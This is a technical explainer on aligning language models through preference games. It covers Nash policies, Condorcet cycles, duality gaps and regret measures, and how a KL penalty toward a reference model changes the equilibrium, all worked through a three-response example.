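# Nash equilibria and duality gaps in aligning language models with general preferences

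## What is a preference game, and why look for an equilibrium in it?

After a large language model has learned to continue text, its developers usually train it again so that people like its answers. This second stage, called alignment or preference training, uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. People find this easier than grading a single answer on a scale. But the comparisons can conflict, so someone still has to decide what a model should achieve when they do.

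Game theory offers one answer, which is to treat alignment as a game between two models. Each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's, and a model counts as aligned if no rival can beat it more than half the time. Such a model is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Training rarely reaches the equilibrium exactly, so researchers measure the shortfall with the duality gap, which is essentially how badly a rival could beat the model.

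Most of the theory is stated in terms of policies. A policy assigns, for each prompt x, a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. A language model is a policy because its weights determine how likely it is to give each response, and it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A rule that always returns the same response is also a policy, with probability 1 on that response.

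### Why a score cannot express every preference

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns comparisons into scores. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y')))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y' for prompt x. It is 1/2 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when y's reward is one point higher, and about 0.88 when it is two points higher. Chess ratings convert rating differences into expected scores in much the same way. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy to produce responses with high reward.

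Under this formula, most people prefer y to y' exactly when y has the higher reward. So if A beats B and B beats C, A has a higher reward than C and must beat it too. The formula also determines the probability that A beats C from the other two probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, and B beats C with probability 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. Reward differences add, so the odds multiply, and A must beat C with odds of 7 to 2, or probability 7/9.

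Real groups need not oblige. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small case with three people and three responses, X, Y and Z:

- one person ranks them Z, X, Y
- another ranks them Y, Z, X
- the last ranks them X, Y, Z

Nobody here is confused, and each person has a complete and consistent ranking. Yet two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A reward function would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which no numbers satisfy. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Cycles are also the only obstacle of their kind: Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that some reward function puts every majority the right way round if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. (Getting the probabilities right as well, as Bradley–Terry requires,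 is a taller order.)

Liu and colleagues also studied how common cycles are in a model where each response has a latent weight. Each labeller ranks the responses from the top down, picking the next one with probability proportional to its weight. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses n grows. If the weights are bounded, the probability that one response beats all the others goes to zero, roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and as 1/n with any even number of labellers from four up.

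The theorem is about small panels judging very long lists, so it is weaker evidence about real populations than it looks. In that model, a randomly drawn labeller ranks y above y' with the Bradley–Terry probability w(y) / (w(y) + w(y')), where w is the weight. A large enough panel would therefore show no cycle among a fixed list of responses with distinct weights.

Individuals rarely have cyclic preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce across many human and animal datasets. So when people are the judges, cycles are more likely to come from disagreement between them.

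Developers now often use a language model instead of people to compare another model's responses, and it is less safe to assume that a model's preferences are consistent. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, asked 20 open models to choose between gambles and found substantial, systematic violations of transitivity in many of them. These results give reason to doubt that an AI judge has a consistent ranking of responses, but they don't measure how often such judges' preferences form cycles on ordinary responses. The test sets came from experiments that had already produced intransitive choices in humans, and choosing between gambles is quite different from judging essays.

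### From preferences to a game

The alternative is to drop the reward and use a general preference model, which is any function P(y ≻ y' | x) that gives the probability that y is preferred to y' for prompt x. The only condition is that P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1. In practice, the model is a neural network that takes both responses as input, whereas a reward model takes one at a time.

The running example is a single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.9. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

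| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

This cycle is too strong to come from a population in which each person ranks the responses consistently. If 70% of people put A above B and 60% put B above C, at least 30% must do both and therefore put A above C, but in the table only 10% do. Song and colleagues explain that any mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1, and here the sum is 1.2. The table could instead describe, for example, judges who attend to different qualities in different pairs, or a trained preference model, whose outputs need not match any such population. The theory below assumes only that opposite entries sum to one.

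The win rate P(π ≻ π') of a policy π against a policy π' is the probability that a response drawn from π is preferred to one drawn from π', averaged over prompts. In the preference game, two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's. The two payoffs sum to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Since a policy can treat each prompt separately, the game splits into one game per prompt.

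A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The example has no equilibrium if both players must commit to a single response, because A loses to C, C loses to B, and B loses to A. The order of moves also matters. A player who announces a response first does best with C and gets 0.4 when the opponent replies with B, while a player who replies can always get at least 0.6.

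Randomising closes that difference. Let v be the best payoff that a player can guarantee by announcing a policy first:

v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games with finitely many options, in which players may randomise. (A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, if an enormous number.) Under these conditions announcing first costs nothing, so v is also what the player gets when the *opponent* announces first:

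v = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π')

But the game is symmetric, so an opponent who announces first can also guarantee itself v, which leaves the player with 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

Some policy attains the maximum, and it therefore wins at least half the time against every rival. When both players use this policy, called the Nash policy, each wins exactly half the time and neither can do better by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The Nash policy exists whether or not the preferences are transitive, and regardless of where they came from.

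To find it in the example, notice that every response the Nash policy uses must tie against the Nash policy. None can do better than 1/2, since a rival would then play that response all the time and win. And none can do worse, because the responses in use must average 1/2 (that is the win rate of the policy against itself). A mixture of only two responses fails this test, since one of them beats the other. So all three are in play, with probabilities a, b and c. Measuring each payoff from 1/2, the conditions are:

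- A ties: 0.2b − 0.4c = 0, so b = 2c
- B ties: −0.2a + 0.1c = 0, so c = 2a
- C ties: 0.4a − 0.1b = 0, so b = 4a

The probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2 and sum to one, so they are (1/7, 4/7, 2/7). As a check, A's win rate against this mixture is (0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 2) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 1/2.

B gets the most weight, even though its win over C is the narrowest in the table. In a three-way cycle, each response gets weight in proportion to the margin between the other two, and C's win over A is the most lopsided. A gets the least weight because C easily beats any policy that plays A often.

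Cycles can also make the Nash policy random. Liu and colleagues showed that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy always plays the response that beats all the others when one exists, and otherwise mixes several responses.

### An old solution under several names

Voting theorists reached this idea first. In their version, the options are candidates, the table records head-to-head majorities, and the solution is a maximal lottery, a way of drawing the winner at random that no other lottery beats on average. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to Kreweras (1965), Simpson (1969), Kramer (1973) and Fishburn (1984).

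The idea came into machine learning from web search. A search engine can mix two rankings of results on one page and see which ranking's results users click, which compares the rankings without scoring either one. In 2009, Yue and colleagues turned this into the "dueling bandits" problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most of the early work assumed that some action beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, thought this unrealistic, especially with many options, and proposed looking for the equilibrium instead, which they called the "von Neumann winner". They score a duel from −1 to 1, so their game has value 0, while the win-rate version has value 1/2. They also let the best action depend on observed circumstances, which for a language model means the prompt.

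Munos and colleagues then made the equilibrium a training target for language models and named the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues call the same solution the minimax winner, and tested their version on simulated control tasks. Both groups proposed algorithms that approach the equilibrium by training a policy against itself or a close variant. Many such methods have followed, and a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, defines "aligned" in this setting as following the equilibrium policy. It is disputed whether that policy, a maximal lottery, should count as aligned.

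### What happens without the equilibrium

A developer could still fit a Bradley–Terry reward despite the cycle, but the resulting rewards would depend on which responses were in the data. Munos and colleagues proved that if both responses in every comparison come from the same distribution, the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate against that distribution. The response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward.

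In the running example, if the data contain A, B and C equally often, the averages are 0.43, 0.47 and 0.60, and a policy that maximises the reward always answers C. B beats that policy 60% of the time. If instead 80% of the sampled responses are B and 10% each are A and C, the averages are 0.62, 0.49 and 0.46. The policy then always answers A, and loses to C 90% of the time. The preferences are the same in both cases. If the data come from the Nash policy itself, all three averages are 1/2, so the rewards are equal and provide no basis for choosing between the responses.

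Swamy and colleagues saw much the same thing in an experiment. They combined three groups, each with consistent preferences over three options, in varying proportions that made the combined preferences cyclic. Training on a fitted reward model typically produced a policy that chose a single option, far from the equilibrium mixture. Their game-based method almost exactly matched the equilibrium. The experiment is small so that one can compute the equilibrium and check the results against it, which makes it convincing.

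Another option is to keep the pairwise preferences but train the policy to beat one fixed opponent. Cai and colleagues place Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an earlier method, in this class, and point out that it doesn't protect the policy against stronger opponents. If the fixed opponent picks A, B and C equally often, the best reply is to always pick C, which again loses to B 60% of the time. Retraining against B gives A, retraining against A gives C, and so on. Repeated retraining can settle only at the Nash policy.

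If preferences are transitive, little is lost by looking for the equilibrium. The response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward beats every other response, so the Nash policy and the reward-maximising policy are the same. Munos and colleagues show that the two can differ when the choice of policies is restricted. They take three responses with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest average reward, about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third response. Yet the third response beats that policy with probability 50/99. This happens without any cycle in the preferences, because average reward and probability of winning are different quantities.

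### Staying close to a reference model

In practice, developers usually restrict the policy softly, by penalising it for departing from the reference model π_ref, a copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model would seldom give. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference model, and that the reference model may be known to be safe. In the penalised game, the payoff to π against π' is P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π', π_ref). The KL terms cancel when the two players' payoffs are added, so the payoffs still sum to one and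 the value is still 1/2. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium for positive β, whereas ties can leave the original game with several. But the equilibrium's guarantee now applies to the penalised payoff, so a rival that departs much further from the reference model may still win more than half of the plain comparisons.

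## What does the duality gap measure, and how does it differ from other kinds of regret?

Training rarely ends exactly at the Nash policy, so developers need to measure how far off a policy is. The duality gap does this using payoffs. Comparing the policy's probabilities with the Nash policy's would require the Nash policy, which nobody has for a real language model. The result would also be hard to interpret, since a small change in probabilities might matter a lot or not at all. The duality gap is easiest to understand in the original game, without the KL penalty, where payoffs are win rates.

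### Judging a policy by its worst rival

The best response to a policy π is the rival with the highest win rate against it. The exploitability of π is the amount by which that win rate exceeds one half:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2

This is never negative, because a rival that copies π wins exactly half the time. It is zero only for a Nash policy. The duality gap has two terms:

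gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)

The first term of the duality gap is the best result any rival can get against π, and the second is the worst result π can get against any rival. The value of the game, 1/2, always lies between them.

Symmetry makes one of the terms redundant. Write M for the first. When a rival wins with probability M, π wins with probability 1 − M, so the rival that does best against π is also the one against which π does worst. The second term is therefore 1 − M, and

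gap(π) = M − (1 − M) = 2(M − 1/2) = 2 × exploitability(π)

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for the game with the KL penalty, where the payoffs also sum to one. In the original game, a gap of ε means that no rival wins more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the comparisons. If the gap is 0.1, for instance, no rival wins more than 55%.

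To find M, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same response. A mixed rival's win rate is an average of the win rates of the responses it gives, so at least one of those responses does as well as the mixture or better. In the A/B/C example, this means checking three rivals for each policy. The last column gives the policy's own win rate against an opponent that picks A, B and C equally often.

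| Policy | Best response | Its win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap | Win rate against uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Always B | A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Always C | B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Uniform | C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Nash (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) | any | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A policy can lose head to head to one with a larger gap. The "always B" policy has twice the gap of "always C" but beats it 60% of the time. When preferences form a cycle, no single number can rank policies by which beats which, so the gap ranks them by their worst match-up.

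The person choosing the rival may know π's probabilities, but not which response π will give. The Nash policy's guarantee depends on this limit, because someone who saw each response first could answer A with C, B with A, and C with B, and win (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6) / 7 = 70% of the time.

The gap is also an average over prompts. Suppose ten equally common prompts all have the preferences above, and a model follows the Nash policy on nine of them but always answers A on the tenth. Its gap is 0.08, so no rival wins more than 54% of comparisons overall, but a rival that answers C on the tenth prompt wins 90% of comparisons there.

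The gap also depends on which policies are allowed in the comparison. Nan and colleagues take the maximum and minimum over a chosen class of policies. If that class contained only mixtures of A and B, the policy that always chooses A would have a gap of 0 instead of 0.8, because no policy in the class could choose the one response that beats A.

Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define the gap. Nan and colleagues use "duality gap" for the full difference, as does *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). But *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses "dual gap" for half of it, the exploitability. Definitions of an "ε-approximate Nash policy" differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues require the full gap to be at most ε, while *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from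 Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) requires only the exploitability to be at most ε. Without the penalty, always C is a 0.2-approximate Nash policy under the first definition and a 0.1-approximate one under the second. Dudík and colleagues score duels from −1 to 1, which doubles every margin, so the ε in their "ε-approximate von Neumann winner" matches the full gap.

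### Beating the average opponent

The last column of the table shows a simpler measure, the average win rate against a uniformly drawn opponent. For a single response, this is its Borda score. C has the highest score, 0.60, even though B beats it 60% of the time. The Nash policy scores 0.50, so this measure ranks it below the policy that always gives C.

Munos and colleagues showed that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled responses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) accordingly describes RLHF without a penalty as a rule that picks the Borda winner, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score relative to the distribution of the data.

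Because the Borda winner depends on the opponents, adding identical copies of an option can change it, which is Dudík and colleagues' main complaint. For example, eight copies of B alongside one A and one C make A the Borda winner, just as oversampling B gave A the highest fitted reward, even though always choosing A has the worst duality gap in the table. The equilibrium stays the same, except that the copies split B's probability of 4/7. Language models often produce near-copies, so this is a realistic problem for Borda.

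*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), however, defends the Borda score, pointing out that a Borda winner always exists, whereas a response that beats all the others may not. It also gives a case in which both exist and differ. Response c beats every other response with probability 0.51, while response b loses to c by that margin but beats everything else with certainty. The equilibrium is to always play c, but the paper argues that people would often prefer b. Always playing b has a gap of only 0.02, so a developer who accepts any policy with a small gap could also choose b. The Borda winner and the equilibrium disagree more seriously in the A/B/C example, where the Borda winner's gap is 0.2.

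*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that in 73.8% of samples of 64 responses to a prompt, the Borda winner also beat every other candidate, so it was the equilibrium choice too. On all three of the paper's datasets, picking the Borda winner gave win rates close to those of two equilibrium-based methods. This suggests that the distinction often matters little when a developer picks from one model's own samples. The choices could still differ in about a quarter of the samples, and we can't tell from the percentage alone how easily a rival could exploit the Borda winner in those cases.

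### Adding up shortfalls over training

A training run produces a sequence of policies π₁, …, π_T, one per round. Online learning theory judges such a run by its regret, the total shortfall against some benchmark over all T rounds. For the preference game, one natural benchmark is each policy's own best response:

best-response regret = Σₜ [max over π of P(π ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] = ½ Σₜ gap(πₜ)

The alternative is to pick one rival and keep it for the whole run:

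fixed-comparator regret = max over π of Σₜ [P(π ≻ πₜ) − 1/2]

The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes inside the sum or outside it. Nan and colleagues prove two inequalities that connect them to the average iterate π̄, which draws one of the T rounds at random and answers with that round's policy:

½ gap(π̄) ≤ fixed-comparator regret / T ≤ best-response regret / T

The inequality on the right holds because the fixed rival that does best over the whole run does no better in any round than that round's best response, so its total can't exceed the total for the best responses.

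For the left inequality, any fixed rival π has the same average win rate against π₁, …, π_T as it has against π̄, because facing π̄ means facing one of those policies at random. Maximising over π gives the exploitability of π̄, which is half its gap. The two sides are equal without a KL penalty, but with one the left side can be smaller, because the KL divergence of a mixture is at most the average divergence of its parts.

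The two regrets can differ greatly. Suppose a learner plays always A for one round, always B for four and always C for two. The best response wins by 0.4 against A, 0.2 against B and 0.1 against C, so the best-response regret is 1.4 in total, or 0.2 per round. The fixed-comparator regret is zero. For example, a rival that always answers C gains 0.4 in the round against A, loses 0.1 in each of the four rounds against B, and ties in the two rounds against C. The average of the seven policies is the Nash policy, which has a duality gap of 0, even though each of the seven loses to some rival at least 60% of the time.

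Low fixed-comparator regret is therefore a guarantee about the mixture only. To use it, a developer would have to keep all T models and pick one at random for each answer, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. Low best-response regret is more useful, since at least one policy from the run must have an exploitability no higher than the average. (The developer still has to find out which one.)

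A bound on regret gives a bound on the duality gap. If the fixed-comparator regret after T rounds is at most √T, the average iterate has a gap of at most 2/√T, which is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. Guaranteeing the same gap takes a million rounds if the regret bound is T^(2/3), but only about 650 if it is log T. Real bounds include sometimes enormous constants, so these figures only show how much the rate matters.

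Best-response regret is the stronger measure and is harder to control. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, assume that the learner's set of candidate preference functions contains the true one. They note that without this assumption, no learner can guarantee sublinear best-response regret, meaning that average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner can always achieve sublinear regret against the best fixed policy in a finite class.

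The choice of comparator matters just as much, because regret against the Nash policy can be low even when a rival could easily beat the learner. In the A/B/C example, every policy ties with the Nash policy, so a learner that always answered A would have no regret, even though a rival could beat it 90% of the time. The same problem can occur when one response beats all the others, as c does in the case from *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. There, a learner that always gives some third response loses to c by only 0.01 per round, yet b beats it every time.

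Borda regret, the total shortfall from the highest Borda score, has a similar weakness. The policy that always chooses C never incurs Borda regret, but its duality gap stays at 0.2. The Nash policy incurs Borda regret of 0.1 in every round. So a learner that minimises Borda regret in this example moves away from the equilibrium. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) puts these measures into one family by scoring responses against a weighted mixture of opponents. Equal weights give Borda regret, and putting all the weight on a response that beats every other gives regret against that response. Best-response regret doesn't belong to the family, because its opponent changes with the policy.

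Borda regret isn't easier to minimise either. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that over T rounds it must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) finds the same rate when preferences may change from round to round, and contrasts it with the √T rate that learners achieve when they observe rewards directly. Roughly speaking, this is because a learner has to try poor opponents to estimate a Borda score, and those opponents add to its regret.

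### Who pays for the other response?

Every comparison needs two responses, which can come from different policies. Most theoretical papers on online alignment with general preferences count only the shortfall of the first policy, the "max-player". Lee and colleagues explain that developers eventually deploy this policy. The second policy, the "min-player", is used only during training, so it can explore by producing responses that are informative but not good. Ye and colleagues call the two roles the main agent and the enhancer.

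Dueling bandits work differently. In the web-search setting where the idea began, users see results from both rankings, and a bad second ranking wastes their time as surely as a bad first one. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore charge the learner for both responses. In win rates, their charge for one round is

max over π of [P(π ≻ π¹) − 1/2] + [P(π ≻ π²) − 1/2]

where π¹ and π² are the policies that supplied the two responses, and the same rival π faces both. This equals the duality gap of a policy that flips a fair coin between π¹ and π². If the two are the same policy, the charge is simply its gap.

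If the learner already has the Nash policy for the A/B/C example and compares that policy's responses with A to check an estimate, the round adds no regret under the max-player convention. It adds 0.4 under Saha and Krishnamurthy's convention, because a rival that always answers C ties with the Nash policy and beats A by 0.4.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version in which each side faces its own best response. If one side always answers B and the other always answers C, the best response to B wins by 0.2 and the best response to C wins by 0.1, for a total of 0.3. A single rival facing both sides can gain at most 0.1 in total, by answering B. Two measures that count both responses can therefore differ by a factor of three on the same round.

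The right convention depends on who reads the responses. Paid labellers lose little by reading a poor one, so counting only the max-player's regret makes sense. If a company tests pairs of answers on its users, it should count both players' regret. Neither convention counts labels, which may be the main expense. In Nan and colleagues' main algorithm, round t uses a batch of order t³, so T rounds take on the order of T⁴ queries, and a bound that looks good per round can look much worse per label.

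### When a reward does exist

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, each response has a reward, and reward regret is the total difference between the highest available reward and the average reward of the policies the learner used.

Under Bradley–Terry, without a penalty or any restriction on policies, always giving the response with the highest reward, y*, maximizes both reward and win rate. It is a best response to every policy, since a higher reward means a better chance of winning against any opponent. The same rival is therefore best in every round, and fixed-comparator regret equals best-response regret. The distinction matters only because general preferences can make different rivals best against different policies.

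Reward and win rate give different measures of how bad a shortfall is. If a policy always gives a response whose reward is Δ below that of the best response, y*, then y* beats it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). As Δ grows, this probability rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1.

| Policy | Reward shortfall | Best response's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 below the best | 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 |
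| Always 5 below the best | 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| 5 below in 20% of answers, otherwise the best | 1 | 59.9% | 0.20 |

Going from 1 below to 5 below multiplies the reward shortfall by five but only about doubles the gap. The last policy has the same average reward as the first but less than half its gap. Rare bad answers add little to the gap because each answer can lose only one comparison, however bad it is. A model that gives a terrible answer to one prompt in a hundred and optimal answers to the rest has a gap of at most 0.01.

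The win-rate curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so the duality gap is never more than half the reward shortfall. If no response's reward is more than 5 below the best, the shortfall is also never more than about 5.1 times the gap. A learner that drives either measure to zero therefore drives the other to zero too.

Win rates have a clearer advantage in estimation. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that older bounds on reward regret contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward difference, R_max, because their proofs infer errors in the reward from errors in the win rate. When two rewards are equal, an error of 0.001 in the win rate corresponds to an error of 0.004 in their difference. When they are 5 apart, the same error corresponds to about 0.15. To avoid the exponential factor, *Data-dependent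 Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows other recent work in measuring "preference regret" against a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

Reward regret counts a policy 10 points below the best as twice as bad as one 5 points below, while the duality gap treats them as almost equally bad. The larger regret doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because Bradley–Terry rewards measure how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much they care. The extra 5 points only mean that the worse response wins about one comparison in 22,000 instead of one in 150. A trivial spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger reward difference than dangerous advice that half the labellers miss.

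Ye and colleagues say that they chose the win probability as the payoff mostly for historical reasons, and they mention the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), as an alternative. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference between the two rewards, so the game separates into two independent reward-maximisation problems, and each policy's exploitability is its reward shortfall. When preferences form a cycle, however, the log-odds payoff changes the equilibrium as well as the units. In the A/B/C example, it gives extra weight to C's lopsided win over A, and B's share of the Nash policy rises from 57% to about 64%.

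## How does the penalty for leaving the reference model change the gap?

The gaps computed so far are for the original game. Many training methods are instead designed to find the equilibrium of the penalised game, which also penalises a policy for departing from the reference model. A policy can be at equilibrium in one game and far from it in the other, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which game it was computed for.

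### The equilibrium as a reweighted reference model

As before, the penalised payoff to π against π' is V(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π', π_ref). If the opponent π' is fixed, the last term is a constant, and the best response balances a higher win rate against a larger divergence. For each prompt, the solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π') / β) / Z

where P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of response y against π', and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best response keeps every response that the reference model could give and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. With β = 0.1, a win rate 10 points higher multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.01, the same 10 points multiply them by 22,000.

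The equilibrium policy π* is its own best response:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*) / β) / Z

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls this solution a quantal response equilibrium, an economics term for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often but not always. Since π* appears on both sides of the equation, one normally has to find it numerically.

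In the A/B/C example with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the solution is about (0.148, 0.418, 0.434). Against this mixture, A wins 41.0% of the time, B 51.4% and C 51.7%. C's win rate is 10.7 points above A's, so C should be exp(0.107/0.1) ≈ 2.9 times as likely as A, which matches the solution. The Nash policy of the original game was (0.143, 0.571, 0.286), so the penalty moves about 0.15 of the probability from B to C.

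### What a policy loses by differing from the equilibrium

Against π*, any policy π scores exactly

V(π, π*) = 1/2 − β KL(π, π*)

To prove this, we take logarithms in the equilibrium formula, which gives P(y ≻ π*) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Averaging this over responses drawn from π gives the win rate of π against π*. When we subtract the penalty β KL(π, π_ref), the reference probabilities cancel, leaving −β KL(π, π*) plus terms that don't depend on π. Those terms add up to 1/2, because π* scores 1/2 against itself and KL(π*, π*) = 0.

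The identity also shows why the equilibrium is unique. Any equilibrium policy must score at least 1/2 against π*, which requires a divergence of zero.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives the counterpart for training on a Bradley–Terry reward, where a policy's shortfall in penalised reward is exactly β KL(π, π*). In a game, this quantity is only the loss to one particular opponent, and another may do better, so 2β KL(π, π*) is a lower bound on the regularised gap. The same algebra gives the exact value, 2β KL(π, π_br), where π_br is the penalised best response to π. For the policy that always answers A, the lower bound is 0.38 and the regularised gap is 0.80.

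Algorithms often come with a proof that the policy approaches π* in KL divergence, so it helps to have an upper bound in the same terms. Zhou and colleagues prove that with n possible responses,

regularised gap(π) ≤ (2n² / β) KL(π*, π) + 2β KL(π, π*)

KL(π*, π) is large when π assigns very little probability to responses that the equilibrium π* produces, and KL(π, π*) is large when π produces responses to which π* assigns very little probability.

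The bound is numerically very loose. For the uniform policy in the example, it is 16, while the true regularised gap is 0.055. Most of the looseness comes from the factor n², which would make the bound useless for a language model. But this factor results from a loose step in the proof. Win rates never differ from 1/2 by more than 1/2, and using this in the same argument replaces n² with 1/4, which lowers the bound for the uniform policy to 0.47.

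But the bound needs both divergences. A policy π could match π* except that, 1% of the time, it gives a response to which π* assigns probability e⁻³⁰⁰. KL(π*, π) is then only 0.01, but KL(π, π*) is about 2.9. With β = 0.1, the policy loses to π* by 0.29, so its regularised gap is at least 0.59. The convergence proof for Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, controls only KL(π*, π), so Zhou and colleagues could not say whether the algorithm closes either gap.

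The two gaps can differ widely for the same policy. In comparisons without the penalty, its 1% of strange answers can raise a rival's win rate by at most one percentage point. Nearly all of the regularised gap comes from the penalty for producing text that is improbable under the reference model.

### From the penalised game back to win rates

The opposite case matters more to a developer who has reached the regularised equilibrium and wants to know how the model would do in ordinary comparisons. No rival scores more than 1/2 against π* in the penalised game. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

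P(π ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + β KL(π, π_ref) − β KL(π*, π_ref)

π* is therefore still guaranteed to win at least 50% of the time against any policy that stays at least as close to the reference model as π* does. If β = 0.1 and π* has a divergence of 1, a policy with a divergence of 3 could beat it up to 70% of the time.

In the A/B/C example, a rival that always gives one response has a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the uniform reference, and π* has a divergence of 0.089, so the bound on exploitability is 0.1 × (1.10 − 0.089) ≈ 0.10. The true exploitability is 0.0175, which a rival achieves by always answering C. The bound is larger because it leaves out the term β KL(π, π*), which the rival loses by not playing π*. For the rival that always answers C, this term is 0.083.

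| β | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best rival | Its win rate | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.308, 0.326, 0.366) | C | 59.1% | none |
| 0.1 | (0.148, 0.418, 0.434) | C | 51.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.01 | (0.134, 0.560, 0.306) | B | 50.4% | 51.0% |

The conversion is slightly different for policies that haven't reached the equilibrium. For a uniform reference, Zhou and colleagues show that the original gap is at most the regularised gap plus 2β log n. They then choose β = ε / (4 log n), so that the penalty adds at most half of a target gap ε and training has to reduce the regularised gap to the other half. With three responses and a target of 0.1, this gives β ≈ 0.023.

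The conversion is impractical for long texts because it requires a very small β. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), there are n ≈ 50,000⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 400 tokens. Log n is then about 4,300, and a target gap of 0.1 requires β ≈ 0.000006.

The bound is uninformative even when the reference model is more realistic than a uniform distribution over all strings. Suppose that the reference model gives each token of a 400-token answer a probability of one half. The answer's log-probability is −277, so a rival that always returns it has a divergence of 277. With β = 0.1, the bound allows that rival a margin of up to about 27 over one half, although no margin can exceed 1/2. The bound might be informative for a rival that expresses the same content in very many different wordings, since its divergence would be far smaller, but the worst rival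 in the original game can always be a single fixed text.

An uninformative bound doesn't show that the policy is exploitable. At the exact equilibrium, the formula for π* gives the exploitability directly:

exploitability(π*) = β × [largest value of log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − KL(π*, π_ref)]

This depends on how much training has raised a response's probability, not on how small that probability was to begin with. In the example, it is 0.1 × (0.264 − 0.089) = 0.0175, as before. For a language model, the difficulty is finding the response with the largest ratio among all possible texts.

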